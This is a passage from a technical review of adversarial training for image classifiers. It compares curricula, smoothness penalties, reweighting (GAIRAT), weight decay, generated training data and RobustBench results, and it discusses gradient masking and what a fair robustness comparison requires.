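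| TRADES | 80.50 / 45.77 | 88.08 / 45.83 | 54.73 / 20.17 | 58.27 / 23.57 |
| Customized | 86.46 / 21.69 | 89.61 / 34.78 | 49.29 / 13.13 | 62.84 / 16.82 |
| H-SAT | 81.85 / 44.88 | 85.56 / 47.25 | 56.64 / 22.25 | 61.33 / 25.43 |
| P-SAT | 83.99 / 44.54 | 86.84 / 50.75 | 57.90 / 22.93 | 62.95 / 24.56 |

P-SAT improved clean accuracy over plain PGD training in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 6.1 points. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 1.0 point higher on the wide network and 0.7 points lower on the small one. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 1.0 point higher on the small network and the same on the wide one. The table doesn't report variation between runs, and differences of this size could be chance. H-SAT had lower robust accuracy than plain PGD training on both CIFAR-10 networks.

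Sitawarin and colleagues rank the methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy, and P-SAT comes first in every column. This ranking weights clean and robust accuracy equally, which they acknowledge is only one possible choice.

The gains in clean accuracy are much larger at higher budgets. Imagenette, in this table, is a set of ten ImageNet classes with full-sized photographs. Each cell again gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy:

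| Training | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 | Imagenette, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 63.66 / 23.78 | 41.68 / 15.21 | 49.10 / 28.00 | 42.55 / 21.05 |
| TRADES | 68.70 / 17.20 | 58.83 / 5.74 | 78.05 / 8.90 | 68.50 / 1.90 |
| H-SAT | 64.27 / 23.19 | 49.85 / 13.35 | 69.10 / 35.45 | 47.50 / 27.75 |
| P-SAT | 66.99 / 22.42 | 52.58 / 12.24 | 72.20 / 31.25 | 62.15 / 20.00 |

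On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, P-SAT gained 10.9 points of clean accuracy but lost 3.0 points of robust accuracy. On Imagenette at 16/255, it gained 23.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.3 points of robust accuracy, while H-SAT's robust accuracy rose by 7.5 points. Plain PGD training seems to have partly stalled on Imagenette, since it classified only half of the clean images correctly in a ten-class problem.

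Plain PGD training collapsed in the extreme case, MNIST at a budget of 0.45. P-SAT reached 97.9% clean accuracy and 58.5% under AutoAttack, and H-SAT reached 98.4% and 54.1%. Dynamic training was more robust than either, at 65.7%, so preventing the collapse doesn't require a limit based on probabilities or eigenvalues. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, P-SAT reached 92.0%, Dynamic training 92.2% and plain PGD training 85.5%.

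### Why Customized Adversarial Training collapsed

Cheng and colleagues reported about 73% robust accuracy for a wide network, but Sitawarin and colleagues measured 34.8% using the original code and recommended settings. On MNIST, the method had 99.5% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that the method obfuscates gradients and suspect that the smoothed labels are the cause, although they did not test the method without them.

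The original experiments fit that suspicion. Cheng and colleagues saw a large gain only when they combined individual budgets with smoothed labels, and neither helped much alone. Instance Adaptive training and MMA adapt the budget without smoothing the labels, and their papers report far smaller gains in robustness.

There were also warning signs. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the wide network scored 73.4% under PGD but only 61.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Cheng and colleagues then added a Carlini–Wagner term to the training loss, which raised accuracy under that attack to 71.7% but did not make the network robust under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy also barely fell as the test budget grew, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of masking. Cheng and colleagues checked for masking with adversarial examples transferred from ordinary networks, and their network classified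 88.7% of these correctly. But a network trained with plain PGD scored 85.8% on the same test, so the test was too easy to expose the problem.

### Reweighting images instead of weakening the attack

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, or GAIRAT, attacks every image at full strength and changes how much each one counts in the loss. It records κ, the number of PGD steps for which the network keeps the correct label, out of a maximum of K. The weight is

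$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

and the algorithm then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 in each batch. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that withstands three steps has a weight of 0.98 and one that withstands seven has 0.02. An image that survives all ten has a weight of about 0.00005, so training practically ignores it. GAIRAT gives all images equal weight early on, because κ means little before the network has learned to classify.

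GAIRAT's aim is nearly the opposite of Instance Adaptive training's, because it gives images near the decision boundary more weight instead of making them easier. The rationale is that late in training, most attacked images are already classified correctly and outweigh the few that could still improve the boundary, which leads to robust overfitting. With GAIRAT, the best checkpoint of a wide network reached 57.8% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 52.0% for plain PGD training, but its clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

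Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the method on CIFAR-10 and changed one detail of the attack. They multiplied the network's scores by 10 before the softmax when computing PGD's gradients. The accuracies are in per cent, and "strong PGD" has 40 steps and five random starts:

| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-20, scores × 10 | Strong PGD | Strong PGD, scores × 10 |
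|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

The scaling makes the attack weaker against plain and friendly training but stronger against GAIRAT. Under the most effective attack on each network, GAIRAT is 2.8 points less robust than plain PGD training. Ordinary PGD with 200 small steps had not revealed this difference.

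Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to subtle gradient masking. A likely mechanism is that GAIRAT's network gives all classes similar scores. Suppose the correct class scores 1.0, its closest rival 0.8 and eight other classes 0.5 each. The rival then has only 14% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so the cross-entropy gradient gives most of its weight to classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the rival's share to 72%, and the attack concentrates on the class that is easiest to reach.

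*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) found the same weakness in GAIRAT and in MAIL, another reweighting method. It also found that its own method scored lower under AutoAttack than under the scaled attack, so scaling the scores is not the strongest test. A GAIRAT network trained with additional images had scored 59% under AutoAttack, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the extra data. The GAIRAT paper concedes that training on PGD examples defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks.

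## How large the gains are under a common test

Most of the gains that papers report for Lipschitz penalties and curricula on CIFAR-10 are between one and twelve points of robust accuracy. Choices unrelated to either method can change robust accuracy by as much.

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack and the checkpoint used for testing. For 13 of the 49 models Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy more than ten points below the reported figure. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the choice of checkpoint changed robust accuracy by 8.2 points.

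*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the settings of 21 training methods, of which only TRADES and Rice and colleagues' method stopped training early. It also cites 2020 benchmarks in which PGD training with early stopping matched almost every improvement proposed until then. This doesn't make those improvements useless, because early stopping might help them as well.

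### Weight decay and other training settings

Early stopping explains only part of the difference in robustness, since TRADES already used it and Rice and colleagues' PGD networks were much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' even at the end of training. Pang and colleagues traced much of the difference to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Of the 21 methods, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine 0.0002 and eight 0.0005.

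With plain PGD training on a 34-layer wide ResNet, those three weight decay values gave accuracies of 46.43%, 48.72% and 52.19% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.1%, so a researcher who tuned weight decay on clean images would not notice the loss of robustness. A network twice as wide gained almost as much, from 47.58% to 53.26%. Weaker weight decay made the networks learn faster but overfit sooner. Cutting the learning rate before they overfitted did not remove the advantage of 0.0005.

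Plots of the decision boundary showed larger margins under stronger weight decay. Penalties on the layers' norms have a similar aim, so they need to be compared with a baseline whose weight decay is well tuned. Araujo and colleagues' Toeplitz penalty raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 by 3.1 points. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under PGD-10 by 7.2 points, though the two studies used different networks and attacks.

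Differences in weight decay can reverse the ranking of two methods. At a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES reached 53.83% under AutoAttack on the 34-layer network, compared with 52.19% for PGD training. At 0.0002, TRADES reached only 50.94%, less than PGD training achieved at 0.0005. Even when both methods used 0.0005, TRADES led by only 1.6 points, far less than the 9.6 points by which the original TRADES network had beaten Mądry and colleagues' under PGD-20.

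Pang and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time on an 18-layer ResNet. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales a network's internal values using either the current batch or running averages from earlier batches, and papers differ in which they use when generating the training attack. Two of the changes are curricula. One raises the budget evenly from zero, and the other is Friendly Adversarial Training, which here allows an extra attack step from each of two chosen epochs. Accuracies on CIFAR-10 are in per cent:

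| Change to PGD training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Budget raised over 10 epochs | 82.64 | 53.65 | 48.44 |
| Budget raised over 15 epochs | 82.75 | 53.27 | 48.17 |
| Budget raised over 20 epochs | 82.78 | 53.62 | 48.48 |
| Friendly, extra steps from epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| Friendly, extra steps from epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
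| Friendly, extra steps from epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |
| Running averages in batch normalisation | 83.48 | 53.64 | 48.75 |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | 82.51 | 54.34 | 49.24 |
| Adam as the optimiser | 83.20 | 48.87 | 44.04 |

Raising the budget gradually made almost no difference. Friendly training gained three to four points of clean accuracy. It lost less than one point under PGD-10 but about two to two and a half under AutoAttack, so a test with PGD alone would have understated the loss of robustness.

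The batch-normalisation setting changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points across six networks, but it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Pang and colleagues attribute about five points of robust accuracy to the differences between the TRADES and Rice settings, and their separate tests suggest that weight decay accounts for nearly all of this effect. Label smoothing helped a little, but they warn that it can mask gradients.

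Batch size matters mainly through the learning rate. On the 34-layer network, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion reduced the drop to about one percentage point.

These effects are much larger than some of the margins in the curriculum literature. P-SAT, which limits how badly the attack can fool the network, beat its own PGD baseline by one percentage point on a wide ResNet, but its 50.75% is 1.4 points below what Pang and colleagues got from plain PGD training on the same architecture.

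### The FastAT Benchmark

The most controlled comparison of smoothness penalties is the FastAT Benchmark, which covers methods designed to be faster than multi-step PGD training. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty of these methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every method trained an 18-layer ResNet for 100 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule, a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, the methods trained a close variant of that network. No method could use additional images.

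For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on images held out from training, and they repeated every run with three random seeds. This table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three runs, and the training time:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | Hours, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
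| PGD-AT | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 116 | 7.9 |
| PGD-AT, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 117 | 7.9 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 32 | 2.3 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 32 | 2.3 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 94 | 10.0 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 49 | 5.4 |
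| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 49 | 4.3 |
| GAT | 49.15 ± 0.15 | 22.06 ± 0.08 | 11.33 ± 0.06 | 48 | 4.0 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 44 | 3.1 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 43 | 3.2 |

Averaging the weights over the course of training gives the largest improvement over plain PGD training on the two CIFAR datasets. It added 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points. It took practically no extra time.

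The 6.2-point gain probably overstates what averaging adds to a good baseline. Pang and colleagues' 18-layer ResNet reached 48.51% with early stopping and no averaging, only two points below the averaged network. Pan and Yao also write that they applied averaging and label smoothing to every method, yet they list PGD training with and without averaging. If the version without averaging also lacked label smoothing, the gain includes the effect of label smoothing, which is probably small.

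Even so, PGD training with averaged weights is a strong baseline. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it has higher AutoAttack and clean accuracy than two more elaborate methods that *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists on a similar 18-layer network. Adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training, reaches 50.09% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 25.16% on CIFAR-100. SOVR, the method from the one-vs-the-rest paper, reaches 49.40% and 24.30%.

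GradAlign, the penalty that keeps gradients parallel, improved on FGSM with a random start by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM achieved nearly the same accuracy without a penalty, only by drawing the random starting noise from a range wider than the budget and adjusting the step size. It trained in about a third of GradAlign's time on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM was 0.9 points more robust than GradAlign and more than four times as fast. GradAlign took longer there than PGD training, so it failed as a faster substitute.

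ELLE's deviation of 25 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 suggests that one of its three runs collapsed. If the other two had equal accuracy, the reported mean and deviation imply about 47% for each of them and about 3% for the third. The same calculation for PGD-50 gives about 52% and 37%, so a researcher who tested only with PGD would have thought the third run mediocre. Choosing the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy would also have missed the problem. On Tiny-ImageNet, ELLE was stable and one point more robust than GradAlign, and it took about half the time.

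NuAT, which penalises inconsistent predictions around each image, was the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy fell to 14.41% and its clean accuracy varied by 14 points between runs. GAT, which Pan and Yao class as a gradient regulariser, was also less robust on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, its AutoAttack accuracy was more than eight points below that of averaged PGD training, although its clean accuracy was nine points higher. A smoothness penalty tuned on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on a dataset with more classes.

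The steadiest fast methods change how the attack starts or what information it uses. FGSM-PGI starts each perturbation from gradient information saved in earlier epochs, and LIET removes label information from the attack during training. LIET came within half a point of averaged PGD training on all three datasets in less than half the time. On CIFAR-10, it scored 1.6 points higher than averaged PGD training under PGD-10 but half a point lower under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao helped create LIET, so an independent test would be welcome.

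A shared training recipe removes many confounders, but it may suit some methods better than others. For example, its label smoothing of 0.4 is stronger than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Pang and colleagues recommend. The benchmark also omits curricula, penalties on layer norms, TRADES, CURE and LLR. It therefore covers only a small part of the Lipschitz family, and its results for single-step training may not carry over to penalties added to multi-step PGD.

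### What more data and larger networks add

Additional training images have raised robust accuracy far more than any penalty or curriculum. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists two versions of a 70-layer wide ResNet that led the public RobustBench leaderboard at the time. The one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 57.14% under AutoAttack, and the one with additional images reached 65.87%. Later networks replaced the additional photographs with images from generative models. These CIFAR-10 results come from the benchmark's model list, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, in per cent:

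| Network | Additional images | Year | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet | Generated | 2021 | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| 28-layer wide ResNet | Generated | 2021 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| 28-layer wide ResNet | Generated, better model | 2023 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| 70-layer wide ResNet | None | 2020 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 70-layer wide ResNet | Generated | 2021 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 70-layer wide ResNet | Generated, better model | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
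| 94-layer wide ResNet | Generated | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The 70-layer network's robust accuracy was 13.6 points higher with images from the 2023 diffusion model than with no additional images. Other parts of the training had also changed by 2023, so the images may not account for the whole gain. Clean accuracy also rose by eight points, whereas most refinements of PGD training raise one measure and lower the other. Replacing the 28-layer network with the 70-layer one added about three points of robust accuracy in both 2021 and 2023.

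Using a larger network seems to help less without additional data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports 56.82% for a 34-layer network and 57.14% for the 70-layer one when both train only on CIFAR-10. The 18-layer network trained with generated images scores higher than both. It also scores eight points higher than the averaged 18-layer network in the FastAT Benchmark, although the two training recipes differ in more than their data.

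The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) used a network trained to distinguish generated images from real photographs to sort six million generated images into ten equal groups by realism. It then trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 plus one group at a time. Training with the most realistic group gave up to four points more robust accuracy than training with the least realistic one.

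Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that part of this progress is an artefact. A generator that produces millions of images will produce some that closely resemble test images, so in their view networks trained on its output effectively see near-duplicates of the test images. They found that generated datasets are much more similar to the CIFAR-10 test set than the original training images are, and that the test images with the closest matches benefited most. Training on the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set gave robustness comparable to training on all of them.

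The 1% experiment shows that most of the gain comes from images similar to test images, but not whether the gain is spurious. A large enough collection of new photographs would also contain close matches for many test images, and nobody would object to training on it. The finding also fits the 2021 result that realistic images help most. A newly collected test set would help separate the explanations. If networks trained on generated images lost much more robust accuracy on it than other networks did, similarity to the original test images would have inflated their scores.

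The size of the effect matters more than the dispute when judging a refinement, because a method that trains on generated images can beat one that doesn't by ten points even if its penalty or schedule contributes nothing.

### Where the refinements stand on RobustBench

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To be eligible, a model must have usable gradients with respect to its input, involve no randomness, and run no optimisation loop at test time. The paper gives quantised inputs as an example of what the gradient requirement excludes, so Cai and colleagues' curriculum network, with its 4-bit rounding, would not qualify.

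The 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard for a July 2026 study all date from 2024 or earlier. Sources differ on which model ranks first. The list copied by Ecosyste.ms puts the 94-layer network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) first at 73.71%, and a modified network of the same size from *MeanSparse* second at 73.10%. Bunzel gives the MeanSparse network 75.28%, which would put it first.

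Judging by their titles, the ten highest entries in the copied list rank there because of scale, better generated images, architecture, combinations of a robust and a standard classifier, or changes after training. None of the titles mentions a curriculum or a Lipschitz penalty. The closest is a paper on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES uses in its robustness term. The paper's network ranks ninth, at 67.73%. Titles are incomplete evidence, however, because a paper can use the TRADES loss without naming it in the title.

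The refinements themselves rank much lower among the 75 robust models. Friendly Adversarial Training is 61st at 53.51%, TRADES is 64th at 53.08%, and Sitawarin and colleagues' curriculum is 70th at 50.72%. GradAlign is 73rd at 43.93%, and MMA training is 75th at 41.44%. Rice and colleagues' plain PGD network with early stopping is 62nd at 53.42%, between Friendly Adversarial Training and TRADES. The low ranks are partly because the networks are older, smaller and trained without additional images. The GAIRAT network that trained on additional images is 34th at 59.64%.

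Comparisons within one architecture are more informative. *LAS-AT* (2022), which learns its attack strategy during training, reached 57.61% with the 70-layer wide ResNet, 0.47 percentage points above the 57.14% that the same architecture reached in 2020 without LAS-AT.

On the ImageNet leaderboard at 4/255, a network from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, which tested a gradient penalty, ranks 13th with 53.82% robust accuracy. It uses Swin-L, a large transformer architecture. The top Swin-L network has 59.68% robust accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy, at 78.62% compared with 79.36%. Gradient penalties are thus more competitive on this leaderboard than in the CIFAR-10 experiments of 2018 and 2019, but they still trail by almost six points.

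### What a fair test would need

A fair test of a refinement needs a baseline tuned as thoroughly as the refinement. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, the baseline should at least use a weight decay near 0.0005, averaged weights, and a checkpoint chosen on held-out images. Both methods need the same architecture and training images. If the refinement has its own weight or schedule to tune, the baseline should get the same number of tuning runs.

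The random seed matters less than these settings when training is stable. In the FastAT Benchmark, the AutoAttack accuracy of averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If a refinement varies equally little, the difference between single runs of the two methods has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points, and averaging three runs of each method reduces it to 0.12. A one-point gain would then be unlikely to come from the seed alone. It is still unsafe to assume that a new method is this stable. A single run of ELLE, for example, would probably have given either an ordinary result near 47% or a complete failure.

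Running only part of AutoAttack can make repeated testing faster. Melis and colleagues timed AutoAttack on 1,000 images with an 18-layer network. The two APGD attacks took 139 seconds and succeeded on 41.4% of the images, while all four attacks took 548 seconds and had the same success rate. Researchers could therefore use the two APGD attacks while tuning and run all four on the final networks, where the gradient-free attack might still expose gradient masking.

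AutoAttack also has to be supplemented with attacks adapted to the defence. On Xiao and colleagues' 2020 model, Square Attack had already lowered accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench therefore treats AutoAttack and adapted attacks as complementary and welcomes outside evaluations that lower a model's score.

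Extra restarts are not enough to test some defences. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier that compares an image with class prototypes, some of which depend on another classifier's predictions. A tiny change to the image can switch a prediction and abruptly change the prototypes, so gradients are unreliable for guiding an attack. Wang therefore attacks several differentiable substitutes, including the original classifier, and uses the resulting adversarial examples against the full system.

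An attack adapted to a penalty that flattens the loss could maximise the gap between scores, rescale the scores before computing gradients, or transfer adversarial examples from a copy of the network trained without the penalty. Attacks need less adaptation for a curriculum that ends in ordinary PGD training.

The two sides should also use equal computation. Matching the number of epochs does not ensure this, since 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 32 minutes with N-FGSM, 94 with GradAlign and 117 with averaged PGD training. The faster method could use the remaining time for a larger network or more attack steps. A curriculum that saves time should likewise be compared with plain PGD training that uses fewer steps or epochs.

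Pang and colleagues' tests of a rising budget and of Friendly training come closest to this standard among the curriculum results. They used a tuned baseline, early stopping and AutoAttack, but did not use weight averaging or report the variation between seeds.
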